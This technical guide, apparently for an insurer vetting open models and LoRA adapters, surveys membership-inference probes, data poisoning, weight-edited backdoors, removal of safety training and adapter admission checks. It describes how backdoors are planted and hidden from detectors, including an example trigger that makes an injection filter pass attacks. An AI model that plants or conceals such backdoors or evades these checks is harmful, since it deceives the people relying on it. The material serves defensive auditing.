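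Poor controls have misled much of the research on these probes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CheckMIABench* that "blind" methods, which never query the model, beat published probes on the same benchmarks because the used and unused texts differ. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *OLMo-Detect* with OLMo 2, a model family whose training data are public. They matched used and unused texts on vocabulary and, where they could, on quality and date, then ran the same probes on deliberately mismatched sets. The AUC shifted by as much as 0.42. The insurer can borrow one of their safeguards by training a simple word-counting classifier to separate candidates from controls. If the classifier does better than chance, the controls are not good enough.

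### Tokens that a fine-tuned model gets wrong

Probes work best on fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning usually means several passes over a small dataset. In January 2026, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski introduced EZ-MIA, one of the stronger recent methods, in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*. Like the calibrated loss, it compares the fine-tuned model with its base, but it uses only the tokens where the fine-tuned model's top guess is wrong.

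Traces of training collect at the tokens the model gets wrong, because each training step raises the score of the correct token by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave it. The score barely rises for a token with a probability of 0.95. It rises much more for one with a probability of 0.1, which may still not become the top guess. EZ-MIA adds up the increases in log-probability at these error positions, P, and the decreases, N, and uses the ratio P/N as its score. A higher ratio suggests membership in the training data. A ratio of 3 means that fine-tuning moved the correct tokens up three times as much as down.

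To test EZ-MIA, Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an old model with 124 million weights, for three passes over 10,000 short sequences, and held back another 10,000 as controls. They did this separately for Wikipedia articles (the WikiText dataset) and two news datasets, AG News and XSum. They also trained LoRA adapters for two larger models, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B. On WikiText with GPT-2, EZ-MIA detected 14.0% of the training sequences at a false positive rate of 0.1%, against 1.8% for the best earlier method. At a false positive rate of 1%, the figures were 66.3% and 17.5%.

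Most of the gain seems to come from which tokens the method uses, and little from the formula. In a smaller experiment, the ratio had an AUC of 0.895 at wrongly predicted tokens and 0.797 at correctly predicted ones. Counting the share of wrongly predicted tokens whose probability had risen did slightly better, at 0.904.

The headline figures apply to models whose publisher retrained every weight, and adapters leave much less evidence. When Ilić and colleagues trained the same models on XSum with full retraining and with LoRA adapters, the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate was 99.0% for the fully retrained Llama-2 and 17.6% for its adapter. For GPT-2 it fell from 82.6% to 1.5%, barely above the 1% expected by chance. They present the drop as a privacy benefit, but it also makes an adapter's training data harder for a buyer to check. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated, since they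 used the same learning rate for both methods and LoRA usually needs a higher one. Detection also gets harder as the dataset grows. For an adapter on a 1.5-billion-weight relative of the insurer's Qwen model, the AUC fell from 0.870 with 10,000 training sequences to 0.724 with 250,000.

Results also vary by type of text. On the Enron emails, a public archive of company correspondence, EZ-MIA reached an AUC of 0.886 with one model but detected only 3.3% of the emails used in training at a false positive rate of 1%. A publisher or auditor who quotes only the AUC could make such a probe sound far more useful than it is.

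*In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Lu, Chi and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how much a similar example in the prompt improves the model's prediction of the candidate text. The example helps little if the candidate was in the training set, because training has already achieved most of the possible improvement. On a set of news summaries, this method detected 51.8% of the texts used in training at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 19.5% for an earlier probe. Both methods require the probabilities of individual tokens, which anyone running the model locally can get but some hosted services withhold. Lu and colleagues also assume that the base model never trained on the candidates. If Alibaba had already trained Qwen on the forum posts, comparing the fine-tune with its base would reveal much less.

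### What a flag means for a decision

Suppose the insurer tests 10,000 forum posts, 100 of which the publisher used in training, with a probe that has EZ-MIA's 14% detection rate and a 0.1% false positive rate.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 14 | 86 | 100 |
| Not used | about 10 | about 9,890 | 9,900 |

About 14 of the 24 flags (58%) are correct, which is too low to support an accusation about any single post. With the earlier method's 1.8% detection rate, the insurer would get about two correct flags and the same ten false ones.

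In the insurer's case, the probe missed 86 of the 100 posts, so a post without a flag is hardly safer than before. The chance that the publisher used it falls only from 1% to about 0.86%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, recommends reporting "no contamination detected" as a result that depends on the method and the tester's access, not as evidence of clean data.

The 24 flags are more informative taken together. If the publisher had used none of the posts, the insurer would expect about ten flags, so 24 is fairly strong evidence that the publisher used some of them, provided the false positive rate really is 0.1%. The insurer can't tell which posts were used, but it may not need to. If all the candidates are poisoned, this evidence is reason enough to choose another model, since the insurer loses little by turning down a free download. Accusing the publisher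 in public would take much better evidence.

Narrowing the list before testing also helps. If the insurer could cut it to 200 posts that still included the 100 used in training, the same probe would correctly flag 14 posts and most likely flag none falsely.

### Data from earlier in training

Detecting pretraining data is much harder. Developers typically train a model on most documents only once or a few times, among trillions of tokens, so each document leaves only a faint trace. Detection is also difficult to study, because a probe can fail either when there is no trace or when it tests the wrong part of the model.

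Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) separated these two explanations experimentally in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. The Allen Institute for AI, which developed OLMo 2, had trained the 1-billion-weight version in its last stage on 50 billion tokens in a known order. Banaei and colleagues repeated that stage but swapped in 7,814 documents of their own. They had paired documents by source, length and difficulty, and they inserted one chosen at random from each pair. The institute's original model served as an ideal reference because its training data differed only in the swapped passages.

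Even with this reference, which no real auditor would have, the calibrated loss detected only 3.8% of documents that the model had seen once, at a false positive rate of 1% (AUC 0.767). Setting a separate threshold for each type of document raised detection to 16.5%, and adjusting for how predictable each token was raised it further, to 31.4%. Repetition made a large difference. The probe detected most papers from the preprint site arXiv once the model had seen them somewhere between four and eight times. Without a reference, the probes performed close to chance.

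The experiment also shows that a comparison without controls can be badly misleading. The model got better at predicting arXiv papers that the researchers had never inserted into its training data, by 0.042 in log-probability per token, because it had trained on similar papers. Being in the training data added only about 0.023 more.

Testing for a whole collection of documents is more realistic than testing for a single one. Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs to detect training on a collection 80% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate. They needed 87 pairs when the reference was an earlier public checkpoint of the same model. Even the small attacks in earlier research used about 250 poisoned documents, so these results are encouraging for anyone who suspects a particular set. But the 
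documents were inserted during a stage near the end of training. Those inserted in roughly the first sixth of that stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect by its end, and the effect of a document from the trillions of tokens before it has had far longer to fade.

Across 18 probes, Shi and colleagues obtained a best average AUC of 0.68. Carefully edited maths problems were much easier to detect than web pages or code. Results improved with model size up to 13 billion weights, but not beyond.

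A more active method might recover some of what these probes miss. In *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) train a copy of the model to reproduce the candidate texts. They give it the opening of a text, have it write several continuations, and reward those that share the most wording with the real one. The reward also counts matches with continuations taken from other candidates, so that the training does not simply teach the model the right answer. Afterwards they measure how closely new attempts match the original. They expect this training to mainly strengthen what the weights already contain, so texts from the original training data should become easier to reproduce than unfamiliar ones.

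On a set of Wikipedia articles chosen to minimise differences in date, a variant of the method reached an AUC of 0.606, while most older probes did worse than chance. Some of the higher scores are less convincing. The 0.924 on arXiv papers comes from a test where all the papers left out of training were newer than those used in it. Another test, on a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, gave 0.984, but the examples left out of training apparently came from a different AI model, so the method may have detected writing style more than particular texts.

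Where a suitable reference model exists, the extra training improves detection little. On maths problems that Yin and colleagues had split at random, their method had an AUC of 0.705, compared with 0.703 for the ordinary calibrated loss. On two sets of post-training data, the calibrated loss did slightly better. The insurer has the base model, so it should first try the calibrated loss, which doesn't need the extra training.

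### Data claims and leaked benchmarks

At the source stage, a probe can test a publisher's claims about its training data, whether a denial ("we did not use those posts") or an assurance ("we trained only on this vetted collection"). Since it needs candidate texts, it can't find poison that nobody has identified. It also can't show that a text was malicious, because poisoned and harmless posts leave the same sort of trace. To determine that, somebody still has to read the post or test the model's behaviour.

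*Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) argues that a positive score cannot separate training on one exact record from training on close variants of it. If users had quoted a poisoned post across several forums, the publisher could have trained only on those quotations and could truthfully deny having used the original. This matters less to the insurer than it would to a copyright claimant, because a copy of the post may carry the same poison.

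Text used to fine-tune a model for a specialised trade is also harder to detect than the news and encyclopedia text used in most experiments. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested medical models with a method for detecting whole datasets. The method missed one set of medical exam questions in every model, and its results were much worse when few comparison texts were available. Both problems could easily occur with an insurance model.

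At the verification stage, a probe can check whether a model has memorised a benchmark, using the benchmark's questions as candidates and new questions of the same kind as controls. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that the developers searched their own post-training data for material related to 30 benchmarks and removed 20,671 examples, which matched questions from 22 of them. The paper describes a probe of the finished model as a complement to this search, but an outside buyer can use only the probe.

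Training on test questions does not always raise a model's score on them. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on varying numbers of copies of a maths test. A single copy clearly lowered the loss on the test questions, but scores stayed near zero up to about ten copies and jumped at around 100. The gains disappeared when the researchers reworded the questions, so rewording is an easy way to follow up a positive probe. *LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) reports that loss-based probes also become unreliable after reinforcement learning, because it rewards whole answers and does not directly raise the probability of particular tokens. Many current reasoning models have been trained this way.

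### Hidden and fabricated evidence

Most of these experiments assume that nobody is trying to mislead the tester, so a test that finds no suspect data is least informative when the publisher is malicious. A dishonest publisher controls the training data and can prepare for a test, most simply by paraphrasing the suspect texts before training on them. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) found that this disrupts the evidence while preserving the texts' meaning and their value for training. In *What Really is a Member?*, Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) poisoned the training data so that membership tests gave wrong answers about chosen texts, which pushed accuracy well below random guessing.

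Someone can also fake evidence that data were used in training, at least for images. In *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took pictures that an image classifier had never seen and changed each pixel imperceptibly, by at most 4 steps on a scale of 255. They chose the changes to make the model as confident as possible in the correct label, which is what membership tests look for. On one standard set of small photographs, a test that had to separate these fakes from real training images was wrong 87.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, because the fakes looked more like training data than the real training images did.

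Gao and colleagues detected the fakes by using the fact that the model's loss changes less when a fake is slightly altered again than when a real training image is slightly altered. Text can't be altered as invisibly as images, but a dishonest accuser could get a similar effect by choosing candidates that the test is likely to flag wrongly. The false positives of EZ-MIA, for instance, tended to be short texts that the base model predicted unusually badly. The insurer should therefore get the posts directly from the forum, and settle the list of candidates and the threshold before it scores anything.

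### From membership to backdoors

In *LoRA as Oracle*, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) apply a related idea to backdoors without needing a suspect text. They fit a small LoRA adapter to the model and measure how much it has to change the weights. If the model has already learned something, an adapter that teaches it the same thing should need only a small change, in a direction close to that of the existing weights.

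Arazzi and Nocera acknowledge that their probe is worse than the plain loss at identifying which examples were used in training. It could not distinguish training images from new images of the same kind, so it measures familiarity with a type of content rather than memory of a specific example. They argue that this suits backdoor detection, because a backdoor is a learned shortcut from a trigger to a particular output. Their method fits one adapter for each output the model can give and looks for an output that is suspiciously easy to teach.

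The paper's backdoor tests all used image classifiers, trained on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits and traffic signs. When attackers had poisoned 20% of the training data, the method's first guess at the backdoor's target was right for 86.7% of models. On one dataset, the full procedure identified 96% of targets at that level of poisoning but only 42% at 1%, which is still far more than the pretraining attacks needed. It also falsely flagged 12 of 48 clean models.

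It is unclear how to apply this method to a language model, which has no short list of possible outputs. The insurer's claims sorter would have such a list if it can only approve, refuse or refer a claim, but three outputs are probably too few, because the method works by finding the one that stands out from the rest. False alarms were much more common with ten possible outputs (41.7% of clean models) than on the datasets with more (8.3%).

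## Inspecting a full model's weights for tampering

Anyone who holds a model's files can alter the weights directly, as the makers of PoisonGPT did. An attacker might change a few parameters to plant a backdoor, remove the model's safety training, or make a base model leak the data it is later fine-tuned on. What an inspector can find depends mainly on whether a trusted original is available.

If a third party offers the insurer a supposedly exact copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the insurer can verify it by comparing its hashes with those of the original. A fine-tuned model should differ from the original, so the insurer has to judge whether the differences are consistent with the publisher's explanation of them.

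### Subtracting the original

For each matrix of weights, the inspector computes

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(original)

and looks at where the changes are, how large they are and how concentrated. The location is easy to check against the publisher's description. If the publisher says it trained only certain layers, changes in any other layer need an explanation.

The total size of the change to a model's weights is a poor guide to whether someone has tampered with it. *Cleave* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 44 public models with their originals. A harmless fine-tune for programming had changed by 127% of the original's size in the measured matrices, while 16 of the 23 models from which someone had removed the safety training had changed by less than 5%.

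Concentration is more informative, and there are two common ways to measure it. One takes the length of each row of ΔW and counts how many standard deviations it lies above the average row, which is its z-score. The other splits ΔW into simple patterns, ordered by strength (a singular value decomposition), and computes the strongest pattern's share of the total:

σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

where each σ is the strength of one pattern. A share near 1 means that the whole change follows a single pattern. That is suspicious in a model whose publisher claims to have retrained every weight, but normal after somebody has merged a LoRA adapter, since a rank-16 adapter can contain at most 16 patterns per matrix.

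### A small edit that ordinary prompts missed

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, November 2026) presents Neural Sentinel, a set of tools for planting backdoors in weights and searching for them. The study covers 18 models from 14 architecture families, with 124 million to 31.3 billion weights. In the main runs, eight of the 18 models produced exactly the chosen output after a trigger. Some runs were incomplete, and a failed run doesn't show that a model is immune. Gemma-4-31B resisted Tanveer's procedure, but in *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in the same model with a method that alters fewer than ten neurons.

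The edit to Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.78 billion weights, took under six minutes and changed 6,092 weights, about 0.0002% of the total. Tanveer then gave the original and edited models eight fixed prompts without the trigger and compared their probabilities for the next token. Both models ranked the same token first at every position. The average KL divergence between their predictions (zero means identical) was 0.000015, far below the study's limit of 0.01. For comparison, two harmless fine-tunes of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting point had a divergence of 0.057.

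Subtracting the original model's weights made the same edit obvious. It changed only the two matrices that convert tokens into numbers and back, and the most altered row had a z-score of 226, compared with the study's flagging threshold of 3. The check for a dominant pattern flagged only one of the two matrices, so an inspector should use both that check and the row z-scores.

Tanveer notes that the result shows a weakness of this small eight-prompt test, not of behavioural monitoring in general. Phi-2 was also the only one of six edited models to stay under the limit, and the edited Phi-4-mini became so bad at predicting ordinary text that any user would have noticed.

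Such an edit seems to work less well when it must also evade the row check. Tanveer completed nine runs in which the edit had to keep its z-scores low or spread its changes out, and none produced the exact output. However, one of these runs used a model on which the unrestricted attack had also failed, and a more skilful attacker might do better.

### When a legitimate fine-tune looks like tampering

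A large z-score alone is weak evidence of tampering. Tanveer also tested three versions of Llama-3.2-3B against the original: one with a directly edited backdoor, one with a backdoor trained in through poisoned data, and one with a harmless fine-tune. Their highest z-scores were 20.4, 14.6 and 14.1, so the check flagged all three. The poisoned and harmless versions also differed from the original in the same 196 matrices. An insurer that rejected every model with an outlier would also reject ordinary fine-tunes.

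Clean fine-tunes of the same base model are a better baseline than a fixed threshold. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measured how strongly a fine-tune's changes act on each token in the vocabulary. Rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78, so most of what the measure picks up comes from the base model. Khilar therefore scored each token by how far it exceeded its average in a handful of clean fine-tunes. For a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top token out of 49,152 was "ledger". The method ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. Five clean fine-tunes are enough, and they don't have to be for the same task, so the insurer could make its own.

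The baseline also needs clean models trained on the same unusual words. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The trigger ranked just as high in the controls as in the backdoored models. A high-ranking word therefore shows that the model learned to detect it during fine-tuning, but the model must still be run to find out whether the word changes its behaviour. For example, "subrogation" might well rank high in a model fine-tuned on insurance text for legitimate reasons.

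A written account of the intended change also helps, because whether a change counts as tampering can depend on what the customer ordered. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, fine-tuned a model with 270 million weights to write code, in some cases with a backdoor that sent web requests to the wrong address. A script summarised each weight change on one page, listing the tokens it affected most. An AI reviewer read the page and a brief describing what the fine-tune should do. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. When the brief said that the new address was intended, the reviewer flagged only one of the same 47 models.

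Bulut's results don't support reading weights instead of running the model. The same reviewer found 46 of the 47 by comparing the two models' outputs on six example tasks, which takes little compute. When it read the weights, it missed all 12 models whose backdoor altered a single character of the address. It also missed all 48 backdoored LoRA adapters, which need separate checks.

| What the comparison finds | Possible harmless cause | What helps to decide |
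|---|---|---|
| A few rows changed far more than the rest | Training on rare terms or newly added tokens | Ask which tokens the rows belong to, then run the model with them |
| One pattern dominates the change | A merged adapter | Check the adapter's declared rank and layers |
| Changes in layers the publisher did not mention | Careless documentation | Ask for the training settings and repeat the training if possible |
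| Small changes almost everywhere | Full fine-tuning or quantization | Compare with clean fine-tunes, or repeat the conversion |

### Attackers who know the check

These methods do much worse against an attacker who prepares for them. When Khilar added the detection score to the training objective as a penalty, the method failed to rank the trigger first in any of the penalised models, although the backdoor still worked every time. Khilar also found that the backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time after all the weights that the method reads were restored to their original values. An insurer that finds a suspicious change should therefore discard the model rather than try to repair it.

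Petrowitsch and colleagues compared methods based on weights, activations (the model's internal values while it processes text) and output probabilities. The best weight-based method placed a word naming the backdoor's behaviour among its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. Training the backdoored model to match the original on ordinary prompts largely defeated the activation and output methods but had little effect on the weight-based one. Reordering the model's internal units disrupted the weight-based method, which then subtracted the wrong pairs of weights, but had little effect on the others. No single method withstood both, so an attacker would have to evade several kinds of method if they were used together. That is probably harder, though the study did not test a combined evasion.

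Khilar summarises proofs that, for certain kinds of neural network, an attacker who constructs the weights can hide a backdoor that no efficient inspector could find, even with full access to the weights. Khilar also cites an argument that backdoors installed by training on poisoned data are easier to recover, because the training process must be able to learn the trigger. TrojAI, a US government research programme on detecting backdoors, concluded that weight analysis works best on smaller models with reference sets and "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

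### Safety training removed before re-upload

An attacker can remove a model's safety training and upload the result as an ordinary copy or fine-tune. A few test questions may not reveal this, because the attacker can remove refusals on one subject and keep the rest. Huang and colleagues altered one model to remove its cybersecurity refusals, and it still refused 99% of harmful requests on other subjects.

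Huang and colleagues propose one check before release and another afterwards. Before release, the developer measures how easily the signals behind refusals can be separated from those the model uses for ordinary work. If the two are closely entangled, removing refusals should also damage the model. The diagnostic rated one of five models as vulnerable to selective removal and the other four as resistant. However, a blunter method still removed many refusals from some of those four, so "resistant" is too generous. The check measures how selectively someone could remove a model's refusals, but it doesn't assure the developer that the safeguards will last.

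The check after release compares a suspect model with its original. It looks for several parts of the same layer changing in a common direction, and for changes that cancel what the original weights did there. Ordinary fine-tuning rarely causes either. Among the 44 public models, the check flagged all 23 whose safety training had been removed and none of the 21 harmless ones.

Simpler checks did much worse on the same models. One based on the total size of the change flagged 9 of the 21 harmless models, and one that looked for a collapsed pattern in the weights flagged 17 of them. A third, which examined each matrix separately, missed 6 of the 23 altered models.

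The audit's perfect score may not hold against an attacker who tries to hide the tampering. Most of the altered models have names that mention the removal, so their makers had no reason to disguise it. The margin between altered and harmless models is also narrower than the perfect score suggests. Of the altered models, 22 scored above 0.87, but one with a different style of edit scored 0.09, and the highest score for a harmless model was 0.03. The audit also needs the original model, and it doesn't work if someone has pruned the altered model's structure.

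Weakened refusals do not prove an attack either. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on entirely harmless examples can weaken safety training. A model with weakened safeguards may still be unsuitable for the insurer, whether or not anyone weakened them deliberately.

### Merged models and bases that leak data

Many public models are merges, in which somebody combines the weights of several fine-tunes of the same base. In the simplest case,

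W(merged) = W(base) + λ₁ΔW₁ + λ₂ΔW₂

where ΔW₁ and ΔW₂ are the two fine-tunes' changes and the λs set how much of each to include. If one parent contains a backdoor and both λs are 0.5, the backdoor's changes enter the merge at half strength. They may still work, and the person who made the merge may know nothing about them. Li, Liu and colleagues list survival through merging among attackers' aims, and Tanveer says that testers should measure it and not assume it.

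Tampering is hard to find in a merged model's weights because merging mixes the parents' changes together. The inspector should compare each parent with the base model, then repeat the merge from the published recipe and check that the result matches the merged file. These checks aren't possible if the parents are undisclosed, which is a good reason to choose another model.

Altered base weights can also threaten the insurer's own data. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) showed that an attacker who tampers with a base model can later reconstruct individual examples from a victim's fine-tuning data. Another 2024 paper with the same main title describes a milder attack, in which the attacker alters the base model so that a membership probe, which tests whether a given example was in the fine-tuning data, works better on the fine-tuned model. The attacker then runs the probe through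 the victim's public service. The attack needs no trigger phrase, and the leak begins only after the victim has trained the model, so testing the base model beforehand may well not detect the tampering.

The insurer should therefore compare its base model with Alibaba's release before fine-tuning it on customers' claims. The comparison doesn't help if the developer is malicious, so removing personal details from the claims is still worthwhile. Differentially private training, which stopped the theft of secrets through bundled code in the experiment described earlier, is less dependable here. Feng and Tramèr found that the loose privacy settings many people use are not secure when the base model is untrusted.

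### Inspection without an original

An inspector has no reference weights to subtract when the publisher doesn't name the base model or the suspect file is the only release. The inspector can then look for weights that are unusual compared with others in the same model, watch the model's activations, or try to recover a trigger.

Zeng and colleagues tested the first approach on their own attack. In recorded AI agent sessions, editing seven neurons in one model made it produce the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of triggered cases and in none of the others. Their detector scores the neurons in the model's last feed-forward layer for unusual size and for how strongly they favour one token. It caught 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). If one model in a hundred were malicious, as in the adapter scanner example, more than nine in ten flags would be false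 alarms.

The detector also relied on knowing how the attack works. With only two general measures of unusual size, it caught as many edited models but flagged 32% of the clean ones. Zeng and colleagues tested the detector only on their own kind of edit, in variants of three base models. They recommend comparing a model with its declared base where possible.

Two AI models also audited 114 edited and 103 clean models without an original to compare them with. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra flagged 83 of the edited models and called none of them clean, but it reached no verdict on 102 of the 103 clean models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cleared 96 of the clean models, but also 47 of the edited ones. An insurer could use a flag from either as a reason to investigate, but should not rely on Claude's clean verdicts.

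Trigger recovery depends on how the attacker made the backdoor. In February, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) introduced a scanner that has the model generate text and searches it for memorised poisoned training examples. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean ones. A backdoor made by editing the weights directly involves no poisoned examples for the model to memorise. In Tanveer's smaller version of the test, the backdoor's target phrase appeared in 31 of 39 texts from the model trained on poisoned data and in none from the directly edited one. Topic-based triggers are also difficult to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that only one of 512 texts from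 a model with such a backdoor was related to it.

### Neural Sentinel's scanner as triage

Neural Sentinel's own scanner combines these approaches and can run without an original. It tries rare and special tokens as possible triggers, checks for unusual activations, and places the candidates in realistic chats. It then searches the replies for requests to run a program, download a file or open one, without carrying them out. Such a request earns the label "backdoored", weaker oddities earn "suspicious", and a model with neither is "clean". Tanveer reports these results for 22 models:

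| | Labelled backdoored | Labelled suspicious | Labelled clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 backdoored models | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 clean models | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The scanner helps reviewers decide which models to examine first. A reviewer with all 22 models would start with the four labelled backdoored and could check the evidence the scanner supplies. For example, it found a token that made one altered Phi-4-mini ask to open Notepad. Scans took between 7 and 146 seconds.

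The scanner fails as an admission test because it cleared none of the models. Rare tokens produce odd behaviour in clean models too, so the scanner grouped all 17 of them with the fifth backdoored model as suspicious. An insurer using it would have to either reject every model or accept the suspicious ones, including the backdoored model.

The "backdoored" label is also less certain than it appears in the table. Tanveer refined the rules using these same models, and several of the backdoored ones are versions of the same Llama model. Even on new models, zero false alarms in 17 would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 16%.

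The label also covers only harm from replies that request an action on a computer. The scanner labelled a test model with a different kind of planted output only "suspicious". A claims sorter that approved any claim containing a secret phrase would request no such action, so the scanner could at best give it the same "suspicious" label it gave every clean model.

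## Deciding whether to admit a third-party adapter

A LoRA adapter is easier to inspect than a full model in one respect, because its file holds only the change to the weights and an inspector doesn't have to subtract the original model's weights to find it. Interpreting the change is still hard, and Bulut's AI reviewer missed every backdoored adapter.

Suppose the insurer finds an adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct from an unknown publisher who says it sorts claims well. The insurer can put the adapter through an adapter gate and then decide whether to admit, quarantine or reject it.

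### How a small file can carry a backdoor

An adapter uses its two thin matrices, A and B, to change a matrix of weights W to

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

where r is the rank and α sets the strength. When the model processes an input, A reduces it to r numbers, and B turns those r numbers into a full-sized output that the model adds to the original one. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the rank is 16, A and B together hold 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers. That is about 0.8% of the 16.8 million in W.

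A backdoor can take up very little of an adapter's capacity because it can be a simple rule. In a rank-1 adapter, A is a single row of numbers and B is a single column. The adapter adds B to the output, scaled by how well the input matches A. If A matches only inputs that contain the trigger, the adapter barely changes the output for ordinary inputs but pushes it in a fixed direction when the trigger appears.

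In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Travis Lelle trained adapters of different ranks on 546 clean examples plus the same 25 poisoned ones. The trigger worked on 53% of inputs at rank 8 and on all of them at ranks 16 and 32, while accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed around 96%. Accepting only low-rank adapters would have weakened this attack with little effect on ordinary accuracy. But a rank limit is not a dependable safeguard, because a trigger that works half the time is still useful to a fraudster, and an attacker could probably compensate with more poisoned examples.

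### The steps of the gate

The checks run from cheapest to most expensive, and the insurer doesn't run the adapter until it has examined the files.

The insurer first identifies the exact base model. The adapter's settings file normally lists the base model, the rank and the matrices it changes. The insurer compares the hash of its own base model with Alibaba's and checks that the shapes of A and B fit. The shape check can detect a base model of the wrong size but not the wrong version. For example, Qwen2.5-0.5B and its Instruct version have matrices of the same shapes, so an adapter trained for one will load onto the other without an error. The later checks depend on this step because their thresholds may hold only for one base model and one rank.

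The insurer then scans the weights, preferably comparing them with clean adapters it has trained itself on the same base model. It can do this without guessing the trigger, but the scan rarely reveals what a suspicious result means. Next, the insurer attaches the adapter to the base model on an isolated machine and tests it with realistic claims and phrases that might act as triggers. It should run these tests at the numerical precision it will use in service, since quantization can change an adapter's behaviour. Finally, if it plans to use the adapter with others, it tests that exact combination.

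| Step | Access | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the base model | The adapter's files and a trusted hash of the base model | Minutes on an ordinary processor |
| Scan the weights | A and B, plus clean adapters for the same base model and rank | Under a second per adapter for a simple statistic, but a graphics card to train the clean adapters |
| Probe behaviour | The base model, the adapter and test inputs with known answers | One model run for each pairing of phrase and input, so 21 phrases and 60 inputs take 1,260 runs |
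| Test the combination | Every adapter involved and the exact strength of each | The same probes again for each combination |

The insurer should reject the adapter if it can't identify the base model, or if a probe produces a harmful output that the publisher can't explain. It should quarantine the adapter if the case is unresolved, for example if the weights are unusual but there has been no bad behaviour so far. The file then stays on the isolated machine, away from customers' data, until somebody has investigated it. If the insurer admits the adapter, it should do so only for the base model, task and combination that it tested.

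Wrongly rejecting an adapter usually does little harm. Red Hat's demonstration adapter for this model took about six minutes to train, so an insurer with a few hundred correctly sorted claims may find it easier to train its own adapter than to establish that a suspicious one is safe.

### A weight statistic that failed on a larger model

Lelle's study, from May 2026, is useful for designing an admission check because it tests a weight scan and a behavioural probe on the same adapters. These adapters classify prompts as harmless or as injection attempts, which try to hijack a model. A backdoored adapter labels any injection attempt harmless if it begins with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a phrase that looks like a citation of an internet standard. A company using such an adapter as a filter would let these attacks through.

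The main group had 4 clean and 30 poisoned adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Each poisoned adapter had 15 to 24 poisoned examples in its training data, and the trigger's average success rate rose from 31% to 94% over that range.

The weight scan begins by measuring how much the adapter changes each of the 196 matrices it affects:

size = ‖BA‖ / √(number of entries)

where ‖BA‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It then takes the standard deviation of the 196 sizes, which is high if the adapter changes some matrices much more than others. The clean adapters scored between 1.024 and 1.052 (in units of 0.0001) and the poisoned ones between 1.062 and 1.119, so the two groups did not overlap.

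This gives an AUC of 1, because the poisoned adapter scored higher in all 120 possible pairs of one clean and one poisoned adapter.

Lelle then repeated the experiment on the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model with four clean and 19 poisoned adapters. The AUC fell to 0.645, which means the poisoned adapter scored higher in 49 of the 76 pairings of a clean adapter with a poisoned one, compared with an average of 38 for guessing. None of the study's 19 weight statistics exceeded an AUC of 0.70 on this model.

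The larger model's scores depended more on the random seed than on the poison. The seed sets an adapter's starting values and the order of its training examples. Scores differed by up to 6.4 millionths between adapters with the same amount of poison but different seeds, and by at most 2.7 millionths between adapters with the same seed but different amounts of poison. Training more clean adapters would not help, because the clean adapters' scores already covered most of the poisoned adapters' range.

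There are also reasons to doubt the perfect result on the small model. Lelle set the threshold at the highest score among the four clean adapters, so none of them could cause a false alarm. A fifth clean adapter of the same kind would have a one-in-five chance of scoring above the other four. The scan also flagged two adapters trained with only three and five poisoned examples, although the trigger never worked in either. The statistic may therefore be detecting contradictory training examples rather than the backdoor itself. If so, an honest publisher's adapter could fail the scan because some of its training data was mislabelled.

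The rank-16 threshold also failed at other ranks, missing every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagging every clean one at rank 32. On Llama-3.2-1B the original statistic was close to useless, but four others perfectly separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones. With groups that small, a useless statistic has a one-in-20 chance of doing the same, so these results are fairly weak evidence given how many statistics were tried.

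### A behavioural test that transferred

For the behavioural test, Lelle placed each of 21 phrases in front of known injection attempts and counted how often the adapter passed them as harmless. The phrases included the trigger, five other RFC citations, citations of other technical standards, claims of authority and strings of rare words. If r(p) is the success rate with phrase p, the main score is

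gap = highest r(p) − average r(p)

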